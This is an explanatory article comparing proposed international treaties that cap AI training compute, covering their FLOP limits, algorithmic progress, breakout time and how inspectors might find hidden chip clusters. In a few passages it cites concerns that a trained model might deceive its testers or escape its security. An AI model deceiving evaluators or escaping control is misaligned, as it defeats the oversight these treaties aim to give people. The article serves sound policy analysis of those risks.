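# How governments, AI companies and researchers received the published treaty drafts to cap AI training compute

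## What the treaty drafts propose

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Since 2023 researchers and campaigners have published several proposals for an international agreement centred on such a cap. Most of these researchers and campaigners fear superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, because they doubt that humans could control it or survive it. No government has adopted any of the proposals. Of the five described here, two contain treaty articles that states could in principle sign, and three are plans or frameworks without treaty language. The highest proposed cap is a thousand times the lowest.

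### Compute, and why drafters limit it

The AI systems at issue are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. In training, a developer passes huge quantities of data through the network and adjusts the numbers step by step to improve the output. Inference is the use of the trained network, for instance to answer a question. Both require computation, or "compute", a word that also refers to the chips that supply it.

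The drafts measure a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and writers on the subject use "H100-equivalents" to express the size of a mix of chips. At that speed, one H100 would take about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand would take under twelve days. Real clusters are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

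A developer can calculate the compute of a training run in advance from the number of chips and the planned duration, but no comparable calculation predicts the resulting model's abilities. Tests for dangerous abilities can only be run once a model exists, and Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that such tests miss failures nobody foresaw. They prefer a quantity that a regulator can measure and act on early.

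Chips are also easier to police than software, which anyone can copy and send across a border. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits, that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors who watched these few companies could in principle record each new AI chip as it left the factory. Aguirre adds that chips can carry locks like those that disable a stolen phone, so that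 a large cluster would keep running only with regular permission from an outside authority.

Compute is not in itself a good measure of danger. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Governments have nevertheless used it in law, to trigger duties rather than bans. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first working example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. The European Union's AI Act also contains a threshold in FLOP.

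### The two drafts with treaty text

Andrea Miotti, who later led the campaign group ControlAI, published the earliest draft in November 2023 while at the London AI company Conjecture. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) has fourteen articles, which borrow from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP, for civilian or military use. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and information security rules. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of their training compute.

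The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review both figures, which Miotti expects will have to come down as training methods improve. States would also report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips, rehearse emergency plans for halting a training run in progress, and set up a hotline between leaders. The treaty commits the parties to negotiate in good faith to create an inspectorate. The resulting agency could lift the moratorium if it obtained compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

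Read literally, the prohibition covers existing models, because it applies to "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use". OpenAI released GPT-4 eight months before the draft, and later estimates put its training compute above 10^25 FLOP, so states would have had to withdraw it. The definitions article counts only 32-bit operations, but developers now do much of their training in shorter number formats. Negotiators would have to decide whether operations in those formats count, and at what rate.

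The other treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with methods similar to today's would lead to human extinction. The book's website published an early treaty draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In November 2025 the institute's Technical Governance Team published a much fuller proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft agreement with commentary on each article and on its precedents in arms control.

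The MIRI agreement forbids new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs need no approval. Post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run, is capped at 10^23 FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles, a developer seeking approval would report its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP to a new Coalition Technical Body, which would then follow the run and could pause it. People could go on using existing AI models, a large difference from the 2023 treaty.

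The hardware rule is stricter than the training rule. States would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. At full speed they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. The rule would therefore cover clusters too small to break the training limit on their own in a reasonable time. The drafters set the threshold this low partly because several small clusters could pool their work.

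Because better algorithms could make a FLOP limit useless, the agreement also restricts research on more efficient AI chips, techniques for spreading training across distant sites, and methods that would greatly reduce the compute needed for highly capable AI. The United States and China would form the initial Executive Council, which would decide unanimously, and other countries would join later. Members could impose sanctions on a state or group that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military operations against it. Members would have to give twelve months' notice to leave.

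### The three plans

Miotti and several co-authors released *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, and ControlAI has promoted it since. *A Narrow Path* assumes that AI poses a risk of extinction. It proposes measures to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, then international institutions to keep that restraint stable, and only then the science needed for powerful AI under human control. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP and require licences from 10^25. Developers would need approval before a large run, and the plan provides for on-site inspectors and "kill switches" to shut hardware down. Aguirre describes the plan as funnelling all frontier development through a single international entity. He would support this but expects it to demand even more political will than his own scheme.

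Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, a book-length essay published in early 2025, would forbid any AI system whose training took more than 10^27 FLOP. Unlike most of the other proposals, it would also forbid systems from running faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. Aguirre also proposes strict liability for systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality, so that their developers would answer for harm without proof of fault. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* sketch one route to an agreement. The US government would first ask companies to refrain from runs above the limit, and would reserve the right to lift this pause if other countries did not follow. It would then register large runs at home, and finally negotiate with China and the other countries that can make advanced chips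 over an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The "Pause Button" report by Al Ramiah and colleagues grew out of AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, and its co-authors include Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI. It sets out a framework for enforcement through the chips themselves, records of who holds them, and law. Its proposals include chips that stop when they use up a licensed quota of FLOP, a global registry of chip production, identity checks on cloud customers and quotas for manufacturers. The report leaves governments to choose the threshold, with an expert panel to revise it. A later plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), proposes a US-China deal to slow AI development and competes with the MIRI agreement for much the same readers.

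### The limits side by side

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found compute limits in four. Their comparison leaves out the 2023 treaty, and two of its entries do not match the proposals they describe. They list the Pause Button report as a ban above 10^25 FLOP, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that figure only as an example from other regulatory proposals, where crossing it would "trigger higher scrutiny". Koopmanschap helped to write both papers, so the entry may reflect what the team had in mind, but the report does not set a threshold. The comparison also lists Aguirre's proposal as requiring licences from 10^25 FLOP, when it requires only reporting or registration at that level. His licences depend on what a system can do, and clusters of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission to continue computing. The figures for MIRI are accurate, and those for *A Narrow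 Path* rely on Koopmanschap and Barten.

The last column of the table compares each limit with the compute used to train xAI's model Grok 4. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that this was about 5×10^26 FLOP.

| Proposal | Form | Training forbidden above | Lower level | Limits on speed or cluster size | Grok 4, about 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
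| 2023 treaty, Miotti | Treaty text | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP, regulated | No figure; states declare large concentrations of chips | Forbidden |
| *A Narrow Path* | Plan | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, licensed | 10^19 FLOP/s forbidden; 10^17 FLOP/s licensed | Allowed with a licence |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Plan | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, reported | 10^20 FLOP/s forbidden; 10^18 FLOP/s reported | Allowed, with a report |
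| Pause Button, Al Ramiah and colleagues | Framework | No figure of its own; cites 10^25 FLOP as an example | None | No figure of its own; cites 10^20 FLOP/s as an example | Undetermined |
| MIRI agreement, Scher and colleagues | Treaty text | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP, monitored | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents move to monitored sites | Forbidden |

Grok 4 is estimated to have used about five hundred times the compute that either treaty text would permit, but half of what *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would permit. The margin under *Keep the Future Human* may be smaller than it looks, because Aguirre counts compute more broadly than usual. His total includes the compute used to prepare data and, when a developer trains a model on a larger model's output, the compute used to train the larger model. It excludes failed trials that humans discard.

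A limit of 10^24 FLOP would also stop far more than the few largest projects. MIRI's summary cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, beginning with GPT-4. Scher and colleagues put two comparatively modest models, the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at around 4×10^24 and 5×10^24 FLOP, both several times the limit. Under the MIRI agreement, their owners could keep running them but could not train successors with as much compute.

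Four objections to the drafts recur. First, algorithmic progress steadily weakens any fixed training limit, because better methods reach the same capability with less compute. Second, verification may fail. Koopmanschap and Barten find that sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents are much harder to detect, even without deliberate concealment. Third, Scher and colleagues themselves expect a strict cap to cause losses for industry and financial markets and to prevent beneficial uses of AI. Fourth, the United States and China would have to accept limits on a technology in which they lead the world, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

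## Whether a fixed training limit stays meaningful

To account for algorithmic progress, the 2023 treaty relies on lowering the limit over time, and the MIRI agreement adds a ban on much of the research behind that progress. Readers of both drafts disputed the starting limits, and other critics doubt that training compute is the right quantity to limit.

### The 2023 treaty and the exempt project

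The 2023 draft treaty seems to have drawn little public reaction, mostly from readers of an internet forum on AI safety. A collaborator of Miotti's posted the text there and invited others to strengthen it and describe its compute limits in more detail. One reader objected that states would have to report "large concentrations" of advanced chips, although the draft does not define how large. The same reader suspected that the clause on sharing the benefits of safe AI around the world would put some governments off, and asked what negotiations to end an AI arms race would involve.

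The reader's most serious point was about an exemption that the treaty does not contain. In a 2023 policy paper that Miotti cites with approval, Hausenloy and colleagues had suggested a "Multinational AGI Consortium". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual work. The consortium would be a joint international project, free to train models above the limit while everyone else stayed below it.

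The reader was glad that the treaty left out such an exemption. The reader argued that the case for a cap rests on the claim that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, which remains true whether OpenAI, the American military or an international body builds it. An exemption therefore causes problems wherever the limit is set. If the limit is so low that exceeding it is certainly harmless, states will want to exceed it for important projects of their own. If it is high enough that exceeding it may be dangerous, the exempt project is unsafe too. The reader added that people could accept a rule without exceptions, but not one that lets a "more responsible group" build what everyone else must forgo.

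States will want more compute than a cautious limit allows whether or not anyone has an exemption, so that part of the argument counts against every cap. The claim that the exempt project would itself be unsafe depends on how much care can reduce the danger. A single project without competitors could train in small steps, test each model and stop when something went wrong. If such care makes training much safer, an exempt project might be worth its risk even above a limit that is right for everyone else. The reader assumed that care would not greatly reduce the danger, because a sufficiently capable system would escape whatever security surrounded it.

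Miotti does not appear to have replied in public, and his treaty leaves the matter less settled than the reader supposed. Its sixth article directs the future international agency to research highly powerful AI systems to learn how to control them, and the agency's findings could end the moratorium. The article does not state whether the agency may exceed the limit in this research. An agency bound by the limit would struggle to gather the evidence it needs, while one allowed to exceed it would in effect be the exempt project. The MIRI agreement only postpones the difficulty, since Scher and colleagues list a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions.

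### Why MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP and 16 chips

The fullest defence of a particular number is MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. It begins by acknowledging that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research unaided. Developers have "scaling laws" that relate the compute and data used in training to the model's error in predicting text, but that error does not translate directly into abilities such as designing a weapon or writing software. The laws also hold only while algorithms and data quality stay fixed, and both are improving quickly.

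MIRI concludes that the limit should be low, and compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible driver brakes. It accepts that a limit set too low would forfeit a great deal of value. It also describes its own figures as a gamble. The first assumption is that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins. The second is that 10^22 FLOP, the level below which nobody inspects runs, would be too little even with methods discovered illegally afterwards.

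MIRI lowered the figure for two further reasons. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and some evidence suggested that AI was already speeding up AI research. MIRI also expected one or two years to pass before any agreement took effect, during which developers would learn to do more with 10^24 FLOP. It gave little weight to an argument for a higher limit, which was that large runs are easier to notice. An observer is much more likely to spot 100,000 chips performing 10^26 FLOP than 1,000 chips performing 10^24.

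The limit of 10^24 FLOP is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues put at 3×10^24 FLOP and regarded as near the state of the art in August 2025. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for setting a limit below what states already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 made the United States and the Soviet Union each retire more than four thousand nuclear warheads. The naval powers, however, knew roughly what a battleship of a given tonnage could do, while the training compute that MIRI's thresholds limit is a much weaker guide to how dangerous a model is.

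The separate limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. For many of these, they had published the weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a trained network. Inspectors could not stop people from running copies on their own machines, but an agreement could still stop anyone from using a large amount of compute to improve the models.

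One reader pointed out that existing laws set much higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, starts at 10^26. Governments might therefore dismiss MIRI's figure as outside serious debate. MIRI's draft is also stricter in effect, because it forbids training above its strict limit, whereas the European and Californian laws impose extra duties above theirs. The reader suspected that legislators had chosen their figures for political feasibility rather than on the basis of safety analysis. One of MIRI's drafters agreed, and hoped that the institute's reasoning would also help current regulators.

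One commenter objected that the limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites was too low. The commenter calculated that 16 H100s running at half their theoretical speed would need 1,981 years to match the largest known training run, about 5×10^26 FLOP, and saw no need for so wide a margin because runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe. By the commenter's estimate, a limit of about 64 H100s would keep an unmonitored cluster about 50 years away from a frontier model even if algorithms became ten times more efficient.

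One of the drafters replied that most of the disagreement came from the training limit. The commenter wanted to keep small clusters from reaching 5×10^26 FLOP, while MIRI wanted to keep them from reaching 10^24. The drafter added that developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which makes an H100 about twice as fast. On those assumptions, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months, and 16 H100s would take two years. Another participant observed that algorithms had improved by far more than a factor of ten over the past 50 years. This is the stronger reply, because it applies even if one accepts the commenter's aim. At the rate of improvement that MIRI cites, algorithms would become ten times more efficient in about two years.

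Scher and colleagues give other reasons for setting the threshold at 16 H100s. Very few individuals own that many, so the rule would hardly affect hobbyists. A lower threshold would make undeclared chips harder to find, and the drafters doubt that inspectors could reliably enforce even this one. They still say the technical body might have to reduce it to eight.

Any such rule must also define which chips count. An earlier treaty draft, published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compared the H100 with ordinary consumer processors to show how far apart they were. A reader objected that most of a laptop's computing capacity is in its graphics processor, so the comparison did not show how much the policy would affect people's home computers. A drafter of the passage estimated that an H100 is between 3 and 300 times better than most consumer laptops at AI tasks, and conceded that the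 best consumer graphics cards were probably within a factor of ten of it. He expected the treaty to control some desktop cards marketed for AI. He thought banning top consumer graphics cards would be tolerable, but banning laptops would be very costly or impossible. The draft left the definition of an AI chip to a future technical body.

In the MIRI agreement, Scher and colleagues write that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. They avoid the distinction as far as they can and define a monitored cluster by its total computing speed. The rule applies if the owner could configure the chips to train or run AI and their combined speed exceeds 16 H100-equivalents. The agreement also specifies how to count operations in short number formats, which the 2023 treaty left open. Developers must report the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision,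 whichever is higher, so they cannot lower the count by switching to 8-bit numbers.

### How quickly the limit would erode

MIRI takes its basic estimate of algorithmic progress from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls about threefold each year. MIRI adds that more recent data point to a much faster trend, without giving a figure. Even the threefold rate would close the gap between the training limit and the models of 2025 before an agreement started. After two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one that took 9×10^24 FLOP in 2025, which is more than the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B.

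The same reasoning gives the time until a run at the limit could match a frontier model. Grok 4's estimated training compute is 500 times the limit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *r* each year, a run at the limit could match Grok 4 after log 500 ÷ log *r* years. The table applies this formula to the rate from Ho and colleagues and to three faster assumed rates, to show how much the result depends on the true rate.

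| Yearly fall in compute needed for the same capability | Years until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 5×10^26 | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 | Ho and colleagues |
| 6 times | 3.5 | Assumption |
| 16 times | 2.2 | Assumption |
| 60 times | 1.5 | Assumption |

At the slowest of these rates, a legal training run could match Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025, in early 2031. At the fastest, it could do so around the start of 2027. These dates assume that progress continues steadily and that improvements found on large models work equally well on small ones, but either assumption could be wrong. Some methods help only at great scale, which would make the limit erode more slowly, and a single discovery could make it erode much faster. A limit that let developers match Grok 4 would have lost most of its safety margin, but it would not yet have failed, because MIRI regarded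 the frontier models of 2025 as not yet dangerous in the sense that matters to it.

Lowering the limit every year would cancel the erosion, but the cuts could not continue for long. To offset threefold annual progress, the parties would have to cut the training limit from 10^24 to about 10^22 FLOP within a little over four years, and 16 H100s can perform that much computation in a week. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also need to shrink, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

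This is the reason for their ban on research. They distinguish three sources of danger. The first is steady progress, which cuts the compute needed by a factor of about three each year. The second is a sudden leap, such as the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress. The parties would have time to react to steady progress, but a leap might come with little warning. The third is a new approach to AI that does not rely on large neural networks and needs far less compute, in which case a limit in FLOP would offer little protection.

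To enforce the research ban, inspectors would allow training runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only methods on an approved list. A new method in such a run would be evidence of forbidden research. The technical body would also test the resulting models to learn what a given amount of compute could achieve. If the ban worked, algorithms and data would be nearly constant, so scaling laws would become useful again and the parties could set the limit on better evidence than they have today. If some forbidden research continued, the body would still see some of the progress and could propose a lower limit. Whether the 10^24 FLOP limit stays meaningful therefore depends on the research ban. Critics have attacked the ban for other reasons, including that it would slow the research needed to make AI safe.

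Even a successful ban might start too late. One commenter thought it possible that existing or easily discovered methods could produce a superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about 28 hours. No inspectorate could prevent a training run that small. The commenter concluded that a plan should not depend on enforcing a limit of that size. This is a reason to want additional safeguards, but it does not help in choosing between limits of 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

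### Whether training compute is the right quantity

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the general case against compute thresholds in a 2024 paper, before the MIRI agreement was published. MIRI cites her on each weakness it concedes in its own approach. A model trained on good data with good algorithms can outperform one that used more compute. Researchers poorly understand how capability responds to compute spent on post-training, or on inference when a model reasons at length before answering. The rules for counting FLOP are also still ambiguous in places.

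Much of the debate since then has been about reasoning models. For several years developers got most of their gains by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge quantities of text. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a working draft from January 2025, Caputo argued that this period might be ending. He cited reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs, as well as the limited supply of text. One estimate put the world's stock at around 300 trillion tokens (word fragments), and leading models already seemed to use about 15 trillion. Companies were turning to systems that "reason" when they are used.

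Caputo argues that when progress came from huge pretraining runs, a regulator could identify the few companies able to pay for them and roughly predict what each run would yield. If progress comes from other sources, he argues, more companies can build frontier systems, and the threshold no longer singles out the ones that matter. He notes that the EU's threshold refers to the cumulative compute used for training, which would cover gains from reasoning only if read generously. He wants regulators to monitor data, inference compute and new algorithms as well, and developers to be more transparent.

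Later evidence supports the argument only in part. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so a newer and better model can rank lower on the scale that the drafts use. But companies remained interested in large training runs, as the estimate for Grok 4 shows. GPT-5 is a problem mainly for a threshold meant to rank models by capability. It is less of a problem for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 would both be far above the limit.

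Caputo wrote about laws that trigger duties, and his criticism applies unevenly to the treaty drafts. Under the MIRI agreement, every process that adjusts a model's parameters counts toward the training limit, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Developers therefore could not avoid the limit by moving compute from pretraining to a later stage. The limit does not cover prompting and other techniques that leave the model unchanged. The agreement lets people keep using existing models, and better ways of using them could raise their abilities without any training.

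Scher and colleagues describe OpenAI's o-series, its early reasoning models, as a sign that the dependence on large training runs may be weakening, and they expect their agreement to suffice only if governments adopt it soon. The research ban covers better inference algorithms, and the technical body would monitor new prompting methods that make old models more capable. But once someone has trained a model that can cause serious harm when used, the parties would also have to control inference, which would require much more invasive supervision of ordinary AI services.

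A developer might also try to spread a run over many small sites. To counter this, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes adding a memory limit to the 16-chip rule.

### Thresholds as filters, and thresholds as bans

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms and argue for a more limited role. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study the governance of compute, argued in 2024 that a threshold should work as a first filter, picking out the models that deserve a closer look. Regulators would then use tests and other evidence to decide what each developer must do. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo and colleagues regard thresholds as imperfect but "one of the best options available" for spotting potentially dangerous models, and they insist on a mechanism for updating the number. The Frontier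 Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up to work on safety, also accepts training compute in its *Issue Brief* as a useful proxy until better measures of capability mature, and suggests using it as one of several triggers for testing a model directly.

Specialists have not settled this question. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts to rate 98 statements and also ran a public consultation. Participants generally agreed that regulators need several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, and that no single group should set them, but they disagreed about what role training compute should play.

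The filter argument does not support a cap. When a filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses the time and money spent on an evaluation, whereas a ban stops the model from being trained. An error that is acceptable in a filter may therefore be unacceptable in a ban, so anyone who cites Heim and Koessler in favour of a treaty limit needs a further argument. In the MIRI agreement, the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP works much like a filter, since inspectors examine runs above it and may approve them. The strict limit works as a ban, although the technical body may grant exceptions for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

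MIRI also argues that tests can only follow training. This is early enough for most products, because a regulator can still forbid the sale, but it may be too late if the model might deceive its testers or escape, or if a thief could copy it. The strength of this argument depends on how likely one thinks it is that a single training run could produce such a model without warning from slightly smaller ones. Those who expect gradual progress have reason to prefer a filter with a rising series of tests, but MIRI doubts that the warnings would be reliable.

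### Adjustable limits and breakout time

Both treaty texts let the parties change the numbers, so neither limit is strictly fixed. Miotti's treaty requires a review at least once a year, which may be too slow. With threefold progress a year, a limit that was right at one yearly review would be three times too high by the next.

The MIRI agreement permits quicker action. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately for thirty days. Keeping the change after that would require approval from the Executive Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the rules, but it makes the rules equally hard to tighten. If American or Chinese officials thought a lower limit would hurt their own industry more than the other side's, they could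 veto the change, and the limit would return to a level that the technical body had just found unsafe. If the limit instead fell automatically each year unless the Council agreed by consensus to stop it, a veto would preserve the reductions, but neither treaty text includes such a rule.

Another way to choose the limit is by how long a violator would need to build dangerous AI. In arms control, "breakout" is the point at which a state abandons its commitments and races to build the weapon. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other powers aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb. An essay posted online in September 2026, shortly before a meeting between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, applied the idea to AI. It proposed setting the limit below the highest level of capability that is safe in itself, low enough that a skilled and well-funded team starting from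 permitted models would still need two to three years to reach dangerous ones. Other states would then have time to detect the attempt and intervene.

The argument for a low limit is that AI helps to build AI. A more capable model speeds up work on its successor, whereas enriching one kilogram of uranium does not make the next easier to enrich. If that is right, the last fifth of the distance to a dangerous system takes less time than the fifth before it, and each increase in the permitted level shortens the warning by a growing amount. Because estimates of AI progress are so uncertain, the author asked for two to three years of warning, hoping the real margin would be at least one year.

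The essay nevertheless treats a simple cap in FLOP as inferior to a target for breakout time, the time needed to reach a dangerous system. That time depends on the models already in circulation, the number of chips and the state of algorithms, as well as the size of new runs. Regulators could trade these against one another, for example by allowing a stronger model if they also cut the number of chips anyone may hold. If a more efficient method leaked, they would tighten the rules to restore the breakout time.

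The weak point of a fixed limit is measurement. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and calculate how long the remaining enrichment would take, but nobody has a comparable method for AI. The author offered personal estimates, including that AI could fully automate its own improvement within one or two years. If so, the permitted level would have to come down from where it already stood. The author's instinct was that companies should destroy the weights of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Even this would move the starting point back only to the best models whose weights anyone can download, which the author estimated were six to eight months behind the leading ones.

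MIRI's agreement, by contrast, keeps existing models and chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout could therefore be quick. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild what a superintelligence project requires. By MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, and would need about two months for a run the size of Grok 4's. A low training limit does not lengthen either time, but it keeps models and methods from advancing in the meantime, so a state breaking out would start with less advanced ones.

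The agreement relies on other provisions to slow a breakout. Other parties could monitor large clusters at known locations and, if necessary, disable them. The Executive Council could limit the production of new chips. A state that withdrew would have to surrender its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently inoperable, during its twelve-month notice period. Scher and colleagues judged that these measures, together with strong verification, made it unnecessary to give up the benefits of existing AI.

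## Whether compliance could be verified

A state that gave up large training runs would want to know that its rivals had done the same. Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres obeyed the rules, and someone would have to make sure there were no others. Most specialists expect inspectors to be able to verify compliance at known sites, given enough access and a few years of engineering, but are much less confident that anyone could find every hidden one.

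*How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, is the fullest comparison of the drafts on this point. Koopmanschap and Barten, who wrote it, work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which is concerned with threats to human survival. They consider control of hardware a promising way to enforce an AI agreement, so the weaknesses they report count against an approach they hope will work. They assess only what is technically possible, and concede that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes might defeat verification sooner than any technical limit.

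### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under inspection. Like the UN brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), which describes compute as both necessary and detectable, they concentrate on hardware. Inspectors would then have three tasks: keeping the chips at monitored sites within the rules, bringing every newly made chip into a monitored site, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. This division follows the MIRI agreement.

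They think inspectors could keep monitored chips within the rules. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to each site, along with tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power use and network traffic. If doubts remained about some of the hardware, the operator would switch it off and inspectors would confirm that it stayed off. As a last resort, inspectors could shut down the whole site, which is simple once all its chips run off one power supply. A lower training limit brings more sites under the rules, which makes inspection more expensive but hardly more difficult, because inspectors watch each chip individually.

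The confidence in this argument comes from the last resort of cutting a data centre's power, which would certainly stop training but would also stop the site from serving customers. Most research on monitoring declared sites aims to avoid a shutdown by giving inspectors enough evidence to let permitted work continue.

Koopmanschap and Barten are nearly as confident about new chips, because so few companies can make them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation at a monitored site. Governments would refuse transfers to anywhere else and halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Aaron Scher, first author of the MIRI agreement, estimated in an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that about three factories in the world made all the processors for AI chips, though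 he said this was hard to confirm.

A lower limit weakens chip tracking in two ways. A small consignment lost in transit matters more when a small number of chips is enough for a violation. Cruder chips might also be enough, and a state could make those in a smaller factory that is easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect secret factories to be a problem soon, arguing that even a small chip factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centres inspectors would be looking for under the same limit.

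Their tables show that the drafts cover the three tasks unevenly. They credit the MIRI agreement with six of the eight kinds of measure they list for finding hidden sites, including satellites, whistleblower protection and interviews, and *A Narrow Path* with satellites, aircraft and checks on power consumption. They list no such measures for *Keep the Future Human* or the Pause Button report.

### Finding undeclared facilities

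If tracking works, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts, because no new ones can go missing afterwards. The search would begin with records. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

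Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest possible hidden cluster, but the bound is very loose. A million H100s gathered in one place and run at half speed could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about twelve days.

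Physical evidence can help verify compliance, though less so at smaller sites. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW), nearly all of which becomes heat. The cooling equipment it needs is conspicuous on a building of that size, and satellites can photograph it without the other state's permission. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling units look like those of a hospital or a hotel, and at 100 the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. Smaller sites are also harder to check because there are more of them. According to estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could conceivably visit every site above 10 MW.

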